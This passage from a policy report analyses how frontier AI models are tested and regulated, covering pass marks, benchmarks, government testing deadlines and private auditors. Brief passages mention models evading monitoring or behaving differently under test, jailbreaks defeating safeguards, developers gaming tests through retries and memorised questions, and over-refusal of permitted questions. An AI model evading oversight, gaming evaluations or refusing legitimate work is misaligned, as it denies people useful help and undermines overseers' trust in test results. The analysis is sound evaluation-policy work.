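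Later changes would generally have to go through notice and comment too. An agency can skip it for good cause, but courts interpret that exception narrowly. The bill requires the department to review the framework rules every year, more often than the EU chairs proposed, but the review only starts the process of changing them. Notice and comment protects companies from sudden and arbitrary demands, but it makes it hard for the department to respond to a new model within weeks.

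### Setting a pass mark

China's current standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly targets public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, and supports the government's system for registering and testing them. The main text requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks. An appendix, for reference only, suggests how to measure this and how to check that the model refuses the right questions.

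| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% safe in each check |
| Refusal of forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Answers to permitted questions | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The question bank for the content test should have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that concern political, security and discriminatory content, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. The test in the last row of the table discourages companies from passing the other tests with a model that refuses almost everything. It would be useful for American legislators to copy this idea, because if a mandate counts only dangerous answers, a developer can do better by making its model useless to honest biologists and security engineers.

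A breach of the Chinese standard is easy to define, since a model passes with 900 safe answers out of 1,000 and fails with 899. Two assessors might label an answer differently, but they could at least identify the disputed answer. The standard can set such a mark because it mostly concerns whether text contains something prohibited. Its list of 31 risks includes subversion, obscenity, regional discrimination and infringement of intellectual property, but none specifically concerns help with biological weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks or escape from human control. A 90% pass mark would be far too low for those dangers, because a model could pass while giving usable weapons instructions in response to one question in ten.

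Chance and practice can also affect the score. A model whose true rate of safe answers is 89%, just below the pass mark, would still pass a random check of 1,000 questions about one time in six. If its developer could run the check five times with fresh questions and report only the best result, the model would pass about 60% of the time. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If the same questions appear in the official test, a high score may only show that the model has learned the answers. A law with a numerical pass mark therefore needs rules about repeat attempts and a supply of questions that developers haven't seen.

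The reference method calls for new questions at least once a month, so the test's content can change quickly, but the standard itself changed much more slowly. The responsible committee published a technical document in February 2024. The Chinese central government's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a draft for comment, followed in May. The government issued the final text in April 2025, and it took effect 21 months after the technical document was published. The American translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation text consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in China.

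### The influence of industry

Whichever approach a government chooses, it will probably need help from the companies it regulates. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the Chinese standard, alongside universities and state bodies. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter but revised it in response to comments from providers. In an American rulemaking, the largest developers could submit test results and cost estimates that few others would be able to match or check.

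A rule written without this expertise might demand tests that don't work. But a company also has an interest in tests that its models already pass, or that would burden its rivals more. It can get them without corrupting anyone, by providing the only well-developed proposal before the deadline.

The FRONTIER Act would also leave much of the standard to private assessors. An applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Commerce Department would have to find every part of the plan adequate, and could take advice from expert panels on particular risks. It would also have to revoke the licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. Letting IVOs propose their own tests is probably the bill's best answer to slow rulemaking, because they could adopt a new test without waiting for a new regulation.

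The drawback is that two IVOs could hold licences with different benchmarks, which would give Cedar a reason to hire the more lenient one. The department could reduce this problem by requiring every IVO to run a common set of core tests and letting each add its own. CAISI would be a natural choice to maintain the core set, if it had enough staff. Officials could also compare the core test results to see whether one assessor was consistently more lenient than another.

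### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

IVOs would have to apply the FRONTIER Act's benchmark, that a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two assessors agree that Cedar's new model will bring $20 billion in benefits, and that the worst plausible catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, which makes the expected harm $10 billion and passes the model, while the other puts it at 4%, which makes the expected harm $40 billion and fails it. The verdict changes at 2%. Both assessors could defend their figures with the same test results, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

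They would probably disagree about the benefits too. If customers could get almost the same service from a rival's model, Cedar's model might add only $1 billion of benefit, even if people paid $20 billion for it. The bill doesn't specify which figure to use, how to compare money with lives, or whether a benefit to Cedar's customers can make up for a danger to people who never use the model. Experts in biological weapons or computer security have no special skill in answering these questions.

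In practice, two assessors might not start from the same test results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of leading AI developers, found that assessors often differ in how they design and analyse their studies, and that the lack of technical standards can make their work inconsistent. Two competent assessors would therefore often reach different verdicts under this benchmark, unless the danger was negligible or overwhelming.

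Even with better estimates, the benchmark would still allow a more useful model to be more dangerous. If Cedar's model brought $40 billion in benefits, it could carry almost a 4% chance of the same catastrophe and still pass. The benchmark also compares totals, so a developer can pass without taking cheap precautions. Suppose the expected harm is $10 billion, the benefits are $20 billion, and a $10 million filter would halve the risk. The filter would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, but the model passes without it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require the filter because it compares the benefit of each extra precaution with its cost.

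The bill partly avoids the difficulty by not fining developers for falling short of the benchmark. The fines in its section on IVOs are for breaches such as refusing access or failing to file a report. But an IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short and it missed the problem. That gives IVOs a reason to be cautious, and perhaps to pad their reports with minor deficiencies.

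Congress could get more consistent verdicts by asking assessors narrower questions. Did the model break into the test network without human help? Did a team of four specialists get past the safeguards within two weeks? Did the developer leave out a precaution that would have reduced the danger at little cost? Assessors could still disagree, but about evidence they could examine. Legislators or senior officials could then decide how much risk to accept, a political choice that the present benchmark leaves to a private company.

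### How mature the tests are

Cyber testing is the most developed kind, largely because a computer can score much of it, for example by checking whether a program gives the tester control of the target machine. By November 2026, according to Ziosi, models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. This largely settles whether a frontier model can hack, so testers need to find out how much a model adds to what a capable group could already do against a well-defended target. The METR threshold, for example, would require them to compare the model's cost and skill with those of professional attackers. A few days of testing on a small practice network gives only indirect evidence of how much a model adds.

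Biological testing is less mature because testers cannot let a model help with a real attack to see whether the attack succeeds. They use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems or practical work with harmless organisms. The most informative substitute is a trial in which one group of novices has the model and a search engine, while another has only the search engine. Such a trial can take weeks or months, and the developer may have a new model by the time it ends.

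The legal definitions also call for different biological tests. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, so testers would compare the model with an expert. The FRONTIER Act covers assistance that isn't publicly available, so testers would compare the model's help with what a person could find elsewhere. A model that explained published methods to a novice could be dangerous, yet it might meet only the first definition.

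Scores in both fields depend on how hard the testers try. The Future of Life Institute found that some developers' reports described flexible limits on how much text a model could process in cyber tests, and biological or chemical results that allowed five attempts. Because one success in five attempts is enough, a model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 67% on a five-attempt test, compared with 20% on a single-attempt test. A threshold therefore means little unless the standard also fixes the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget.

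Testing for loss of control is harder because testers need to know what a model would do as well as what it can do. They can place a model in an artificial environment and see whether it evades monitoring or gets into a forbidden system, but it may behave differently under test. The environment can also fail to contain the model, as the Hugging Face breach showed. There is no agreed set of scenarios that a model must pass before a developer can call it controllable.

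The law barely addresses automated AI research, in which models develop better models. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, it counts as a catastrophic risk only if it leads to one of the listed harms, and it isn't among the four categories in the EU Code. Ziosi lists the full automation of AI research among the new challenges California still has to address. Developers can measure how well a model writes code or runs experiments, but legislators haven't decided which results should have legal consequences.

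A single testing requirement for all four risks would therefore require more than testers can deliver. It would make sense to require standard tests for cyber risk now and, for the other three, to have developers explain their methods and uncertainties. The agency could add standard tests for those risks as the science improved.

### Why a statute shouldn't name a test

Benchmarks can quickly stop being useful. In November 2023 a group led by David Rein published GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which specialists scored about 65% and GPT-4 scored 39%. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outperformed specialists on a selected subset of the questions. If Congress had passed a law in January 2024 requiring extra safety checks for any model that beat specialists on that subset, the law would have done nothing for several months and then covered each new leading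 model without showing which were more dangerous.

Other benchmarks are faulty. Developers had used MMLU, a broad exam released in 2020, for almost four years before Aryo Gema and colleagues reported in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 57% of the virology questions they checked contained errors. A legislator who wanted a simple biology test in 2021 might well have chosen MMLU.

Europe has had a similar problem with a number in a statute. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. When the Act passed, this threshold applied to a handful of models. By July 2025, the chairs who drafted the European Commission safety chapter had warned of estimates that it would apply to hundreds within a few years, although they had written the rules for only about 5 to 15 providers. The Commission can update that threshold, but if a statute names a test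 and gives nobody the power to replace it, only the legislature can correct a mistake.

If a law names a test, developers will practise on it, and its questions and answers may end up in their training data. Keeping the questions secret helps, but it makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Secrecy might have let the errors in the virology questions remain for longer.

A better statute would name the dangers to be tested for and the kind of evidence required, and direct an agency to maintain a list of approved tests. The agency could replace a test once most models passed it or researchers found serious errors in it. To protect companies from last-minute changes, each model could be subject to the list in force 60 days before its release, with an exception for urgent dangers. Congress would have to say clearly that the agency could change the list without a full rulemaking, or companies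 might argue in court that every new test needed its own comment period.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and it refuses every time. This sounds reassuring, but it doesn't show that the safeguards never fail. If *p* is the probability of failure on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that the result doesn't exclude at the 95% confidence level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

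(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean attempts, the upper bound is about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test rules out only rates above that bound. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean attempts, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million.

A 1% failure rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. At that rate, a person who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a person who made 300, the same number as the testers, would have a 95% chance. To prevent this, the developer would have to notice the attempts and block the account before one of them worked.

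Real attempts at misuse also break the assumptions behind the calculation. The testers' 300 prompts may be 30 versions each of ten ideas. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have made only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. An honest report would therefore describe both the number of prompts and how they differed.

The prompts also have to represent what attackers will do, and they can't, because attackers adapt. They study each refusal, change their approach and keep whatever works. One person can then publish a working method for thousands of others to copy. A method that no tester thought of might work almost every time, even though the model refused all 300 of the testers' prompts. A test of average prompts doesn't measure the success rate of the best method attackers can find, which is the rate that matters to them.

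Capability evaluations have a similar weakness. If a model fails 300 times to break into a test network, the calculation gives an upper limit on its success rate only with the tools, instructions and computing power that the testers gave it. That limit doesn't apply to the same model with better tools a month later.

For safeguards, a law could instead require a minimum amount of skilled testing effort. For example, a team with specified expertise might have to spend 200 hours looking for a general way past the protections, with access to earlier successful methods, and report how long each success took. This wouldn't give an exact probability of catastrophe either, but learning that the team found a reliable method in six hours would help an official judge the risk from a determined attacker more than a 99% refusal rate would.

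## Testing by a government institute against a deadline

A 200-hour search for a way past a model's safeguards takes five testers about a week, or one tester five weeks. If a government institute does this work, it needs access to the model for a period before public release. Proposals for that period range from two weeks to three months, and they differ on what should happen if it ends before the tests are finished.

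### From notice to publication

Suppose Cedar plans to release a model on 1 June, and the law gives the institute 30 days to test it before release. Cedar would have to give notice some weeks before testing starts, so that the institute could reserve staff and computers. A useful notice would describe the model, how customers will use it, and any dangerous abilities that Cedar's own tests have found.

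Cedar also has to know whether the law covers the model. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on a classified test of the model's cyber abilities. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government could publish the level that triggers a review and still keep its methods secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with published limits on things like encryption bit length.

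Testers next need access to the model. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in July, would go further by requiring developers to hand over the weights, the configuration files and the software needed to run the model. With the weights, testers could train the model further and ask it questions that Cedar never sees. But thieves would have a second place to steal the model from.

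Testers can't send classified questions about weapons to Cedar's servers, so they need to run the model on a classified system. CAISI's agreements allow for this, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. The Institute for Security and Technology expects computing power to be a fairly small problem, since testers run the model but don't train it. It is more worried about hiring scarce specialists and building the classified systems. It also warns that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements between agencies don't yet exist in usable form.

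After the tests, the institute would send Cedar its draft findings. Cedar might show that the model had failed a task only because the test software crashed, or it might fix a weakness and ask for another test. OpenAI described a similar quick exchange in September 2025. CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and had built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. Fixes like this may be the most useful result of government testing, and the government doesn't need power over releases to get them.

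The last step is publication. OpenAI's blueprint would require the developer to disclose CAISI's findings and explain how it responded. Some details would have to stay secret because they would help attackers, but a developer could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing result. For developers' transparency reports, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the developer file a complete, confidential version with a regulator, and that someone be assigned to settle disputes about what the developer may remove from the public version. This would also work for CAISI's findings.

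If each of the four other steps takes three days (installing the model, drafting the findings, hearing Cedar's reply, and retesting and publishing), the institute has 18 of the 30 days left for the main tests.

### What CAISI and UK AISI have disclosed

CAISI's testing agreements began with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since those first agreements. This rate is only a rough guide to its capacity, because CAISI's announcement omits how long each evaluation took, which models were tested and what the results were.

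The British government's testing body, UK AISI, also depends on developers' consent. When it opened in 2023, it said it wasn't a regulator and wouldn't declare any model safe. Developers have still given it a lot of access. In the same September 2025 account, OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, using versions of the models without the usual refusals. OpenAI also said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

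The public may not learn test results until weeks after a model's release, as happened with the two institutes' joint tests in 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October, but published their report four weeks later, on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes' report followed 13 days later. The Sonnet report said that publicly known methods had got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of the American tests, which a company choosing a model in October would have wanted to know. Both reports also warned that the testers had limited time and resources.

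The federal reviews of summer 2026 are harder to assess. De Mooy describes two weeks in which OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to approved organisations, under a process with no published criteria or defined timelines. Officials may have spent more or less than two weeks on tests.

Neither institute has much money compared with the companies whose models it tests. In 2025, UK AISI reported on its website that it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Even with that budget, CAISI would compete with AI companies for the same few specialists. It would have to hire people who had worked at those companies, so it would need rules to stop them from judging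 a recent employer's model.

### How long the government would have

The order's 30-day limit was shorter than the administration first planned. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", who may also get it before the public. If Cedar gave the government the full 30 days and then gave its partners two weeks, the government would have the model 44 days before the public did. But the framework is voluntary, so Cedar could give the government one day or none.

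Outsiders can't tell how the framework works in practice. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the agencies finished it by their 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 4 August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators demanded answers about the government's opaque standards, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the government keeps to its own time limits.

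Warner has proposed two mandatory alternatives. His July bill, which King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* identifies as S.5061, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA could then offer non-binding security guidance. The bill doesn't forbid a developer that gave access on time from releasing the model before the NSA has finished. In effect, this is release by default after 21 days, though the bill doesn't use that term.

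The bill would fine a developer that breaks the rule at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance, but it sets no deadline for the NSA to provide that guidance in that case. A developer that gave the NSA access one day late could therefore keep paying because the NSA was slow. Congress could avoid this by stopping the fine 21 days after the NSA gets access to the model.

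Warner introduced his second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would create an AI Safety Board and give it access to models 45 days before release. A Republican objection blocked the bill in September. Warner said he would keep pushing it, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. A single senator can block a bill when its sponsor tries to pass it without a vote, so the setback doesn't show how much support the bill has.

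The table shows how much time each version would leave for the main tests if the other steps took 12 days, as in Cedar's case.

| Version | Days of access | Days left for the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| What some in industry wanted from the order | 14 | 2 |
| Warner's July bill | 21 | 9 |
| The order as signed | Up to 30 | Up to 18 |
| AI Safety Board bill | 45 | 33 |
| May draft of the order | Up to 90 | Up to 78 |

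Two days is enough to run automated tests, but not to look for new ways to get past the safeguards. Only the longest of these periods might allow a full trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. An institute would have to run such trials on earlier models and estimate how much the new one adds.

OpenAI's blueprint leaves the number of days to Congress. It would also delay the requirement until CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", without specifying who decides when that is. If an administration that disliked the requirement made that decision, it might never let the requirement take effect. Congress could instead set a starting date and fund CAISI to be ready by then.

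### The dispute over release by default

The blueprint allows release whenever CAISI misses its deadline, so the Institute for Security and Technology objects that the mandate would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. CAISI would probably be busiest when several developers were releasing new models at once, which is also when competitive pressure to cut corners would be greatest. The Institute points out that precautionary rules usually make a product wait if the regulator is too busy to review it.

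The Institute suggests giving CAISI enough money to keep up with the flow of models, or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. It accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and the public. But it thinks disclosure and liability are weak protection against the worst harms, because neither can undo a catastrophe.

The reply is that a developer that can't release its model until officials finish is in the same position as one that needs a licence. Officials could keep the model off the market just by not finishing, without rejecting it or giving a reason. Carvao warns that a safety review can gradually turn into licensing. He also quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, who fears that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley."

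This is a good argument against an open-ended wait, but a weaker one against the institute's extension. If the law allows one extension of 15 days, Cedar knows when it hands over the model that it can release the model within 45 days, whatever officials do. An extension would become a licence only if officials could keep renewing it, so the statute should forbid a second one. The statute should also start the testing period when the institute has working access. Otherwise Cedar could use up the time by supplying a model that didn't run, or officials could delay the start by asking for one more document.

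The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation, which partly answers the Institute's objection. If CAISI missed its deadline, Cedar could sell its model to the public but not to the government, so it would still have a reason to help CAISI finish. This incentive would be strong for a company with large federal contracts but would have almost no effect on one without them.

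### Seven models and four teams

Suppose an institute has four teams, and each takes 30 days to evaluate a model. The law gives the institute 30 days from the date of access to finish an evaluation. If seven models arrive on the same day, the institute needs 210 team-days to evaluate them all but has only 120 before the deadline.

Under release by default, the teams evaluate the first four models, and on day 30 the developers of the other three can release them untested. The institute could instead divide its time equally, but each model would then get about 17 days of work, which is too little for a complete evaluation.

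With a 15-day extension, the teams start on the remaining three models on day 30 and are halfway through when the extension ends. If the fourth team could take over some of the work, each model would get the equivalent of 20 days of one team's work. Partial testing is much better than none, especially if the teams run the most important tests first. But they can't finish evaluating a model that spent the first 30 days in a queue if the extension is shorter than a full evaluation.

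| Rule | Result for the seven models | Last release |
|---|---|---|
| Release by default | Four evaluated, three untested | Day 30 |
| One 15-day extension | Four evaluated, three half evaluated | Day 45 |
| Priority by risk | The four that seem riskiest evaluated, three untested | Day 30 |
| No release until evaluated | All seven evaluated | Day 60 |

The extension also affects the next month. Suppose four more models arrive on day 30, normally the most the institute can handle. One team is free, but the other three are busy until day 45, so three of the new models have to wait. The teams finish testing them on day 75, when the extensions for those models run out. If four models keep arriving every month, three developers will be delayed by 15 days each month until a month with fewer arrivals. Under release by default, the first month's three untested models would have left the queue, and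 the institute would have started the second month with all its teams free.

Testing the riskiest models first makes better use of the institute's capacity, though it doesn't add any. If the institute takes models in a random order, there is a 43% chance that the most dangerous of the seven will be among the three it doesn't test. A ranking based on each model's compute, its planned uses and the results for earlier models would probably do much better. It would also remove an incentive for developers to submit models when the institute is busy, because joining the queue late would no longer help them avoid testing for a dangerous model.

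The ranking shouldn't depend only on what developers report, because that would reward careless testing. The institute could screen all seven models itself, but if each screening took two team-days, the total would be 14 team-days. Each team would use three and a half days on screening and have 26 and a half left for a 30-day evaluation.

The best rule probably combines a short screening of every model, full evaluations for the riskiest, and a single extension for any high-risk model whose evaluation isn't finished. In this example, the extension would have to be 30 days to allow a full evaluation of a model that had waited in the queue. That is a long delay, so it would make sense to reserve it for models with worrying screening results. Developers could release the other models on day 30.

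More money would help, but a law that covers few models needs an institute that can handle sudden rushes. Four teams working all year could complete 48 evaluations, or four a month. If five developers had to test only their new models, and each released one a year, the teams would be idle about 90% of the time, yet all five models could still arrive in the same month. The institute could develop tests in quiet months and borrow evaluators from other agencies in busy ones. If the law also covered ten notable changes a year from each developer, the institute would have 55 evaluations a year and would fall behind even if they were evenly spread.

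### What deadlines did to drug review

The best-known evidence on how deadlines affect safety reviews comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the agency, which in return aims to decide on most applications within a set time. The original targets were six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others, and the agency later cut the 12-month target to ten.

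Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effects of the deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that approvals bunched up in the last weeks before the deadlines, and that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
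|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs had these problems. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn, with an interval from under 3% to 36%.

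Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, challenged the study's data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors in the data but stood by their main conclusion. The original odds ratios are therefore not reliable as exact figures. A further study by Carpenter and three other colleagues, published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2012, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

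Neither study proves that haste caused the problems. Officials didn't choose at random which drugs to approve just before a deadline, and a drug with ambiguous evidence may both take longer to review and be more likely to cause harm. But the bunching of approvals is hard to explain without the deadlines, and it is plausible that some reviewers settled their doubts too quickly to meet them.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster review under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to drugs. They calculated that even if the system had caused every safety withdrawal, the loss would have been about 56,000 years. So a deadline can be worth having even if it makes some decisions worse. The balance could be different for AI models, because a single catastrophe could outweigh the benefits of many early releases.

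A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so a reviewer who is running out of time has to choose between a hasty approval and a missed target. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI wouldn't approve anything, and its testers could report that they hadn't finished. An advantage of release by default is therefore that the deadline puts less pressure on testers to declare a model safe.

Some pressure would remain if Congress judged CAISI by how many evaluations it finished on time, since testers could meet the target by calling a thin evaluation complete. Congress could make this harder by requiring each report to list the planned tests CAISI skipped or cut short. It could also let testers keep the model after release to finish their work, so a missed deadline would delay the findings but not cancel them.

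## Testing and audit by private organisations

A government institute can run out of testers when several developers submit models at once. A legislature can add capacity by requiring developers to hire private assessors, as most current American proposals do. The statute must then specify who may do the work, who pays for it, what assessors may see, who reads their findings, and what happens to assessors who do poor work.

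Under the FRONTIER Act, a private assessor can recommend changes but can't order them. This is a sensible legal precaution because American courts generally let private bodies help an agency only if the agency keeps the final say. In 2022, a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write horse-racing rules that the Federal Trade Commission could barely change. Congress responded by giving the commission the power to change them.

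### Two questions for an assessor

An assessor can check whether a company followed its own framework, or judge whether the framework is good enough. Cedar, for example, promised that two outside teams would each spend four weeks attacking any new model. A competent accountant could check whether Cedar kept this promise from the contracts and time sheets. To judge whether this much testing is enough, the assessor needs people who have attacked similar models, and they may disagree.

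A company can easily comply with an undemanding framework, and a company that breaches a demanding one may still have tested its model well. If Cedar promised eight weeks of attacks on its model but delivered seven, the model might still be the best tested on the market.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the annual auditor checks compliance and the IVO assesses adequacy. However, the developer's response to each IVO report must include a summary of the IVO's finding on whether the developer kept to its framework. Cedar would therefore pay two firms to look at much of the same evidence. The bill could save some money by letting the IVO rely on the auditor's work.

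According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the state's SB 813 counted both checks of compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as covered audits. The enacted definition includes only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, although an auditor must still show expertise in assessing risk to become an IVO.

An assessor could answer either question without testing a model. The FRONTIER Act defines an IVO's assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations. The IVO can demand access to systems and must list its benchmarks when it applies for a licence, so the Commerce Department could insist that it test models. But the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't itself require the IVO to run any tests. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would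 require evaluators to examine the models themselves and give their own view of the risks.

### The auditor and the IVO in the FRONTIER Act

A large developer would choose its own auditor for the annual compliance audit. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would need experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but it wouldn't need a licence, so the Commerce Department would have none to revoke.

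The auditor's report would have to cover whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the strength of the developer's internal controls. It would also have to name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer would receive the report first and have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, so it could press for gentler wording before anyone else saw the findings.

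The IVO would have to send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, which makes such pressure harder. The bill then sets a timetable:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer and the Commerce Department receive the report |
| By day 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about each recommendation |
| Within 7 days of that reply | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
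| By day 30 | The developer sends the department a response that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted report |

The IVO would also have to file a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for instance because a model had shown a new ability. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

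An IVO could lose its licence if its plan proved misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if it stopped being independent of the AI industry. If a model it had verified later fell short, the IVO would have a defence only if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

The duty to hire an IVO could take a long time to start, because it begins a year after the department first licenses one that can take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. Cedar wouldn't have to hire an IVO until June 2029 if the department then took six months to license the first one. The duty would never begin if no organisation qualified. The compliance audit has no such condition and would be due within a year of enactment for any company already in the large tier.

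### State laws and Anthropic's draft bill

California's two laws regulate assessors without requiring frontier developers to hire any. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the company being assessed may pay the IVO reasonable market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

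Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a much stronger reason to use the scheme. In one, certification of a model would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows the state's standards counts only as relevant evidence. The stronger protection would have attracted more developers but also made a lenient certifier very valuable to them. As enacted, the law gives a developer little reason to hire an IVO beyond reputation and perhaps the demands of its customers.

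AB 1405 applies to a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law must first register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from assessing their own earlier work and individuals from auditing matters they were responsible for as employees during the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bans job talks only while the person is working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company within days of signing the report.

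An accounting firm with a California permit can follow its profession's independence rules instead of those in the new law. This should quickly increase the number of available auditors. Accountants have long experience of checking internal controls, but few have tested whether a model will help with a cyberattack.

CNA reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators if the fee didn't depend on the outcome. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The June framework gives more detail about access and publication, so the table combines it with the draft.

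| Assessor | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who gets the findings | How it loses its status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act auditor | The developer | Records, staff and systems, under the developer's security rules | The developer first, then the Commerce Department and the public | It has no licence to lose |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | The developer chooses, and presumably pays | Unredacted records, staff and systems, on request | The developer and the department together, then the public | The department revokes its licence |
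| Anthropic's evaluator | The developer hires it and may pay | The most capable models, unredacted risk reports and answers to questions | The public, and the department within 72 hours if danger is imminent | The agency could reject an evaluation by an unqualified evaluator |
| SB 813 IVO | Whoever hires it; the assessed company may pay | Whatever the contract allows | The client; the state gets an annual report on methods and funding | The state suspends or ends its designation |
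| AB 1405 auditor | Whoever hires it; the audited company may pay | Whatever the contract allows | The audited company | The state removes it after notice and a chance to correct or contest the fault |

Both Californian laws let the contract determine what access the auditor gets, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to list material gaps in the evidence or access it received. That list helps only if someone other than the client reads the report, and the law doesn't require the auditor to send it to anyone else.

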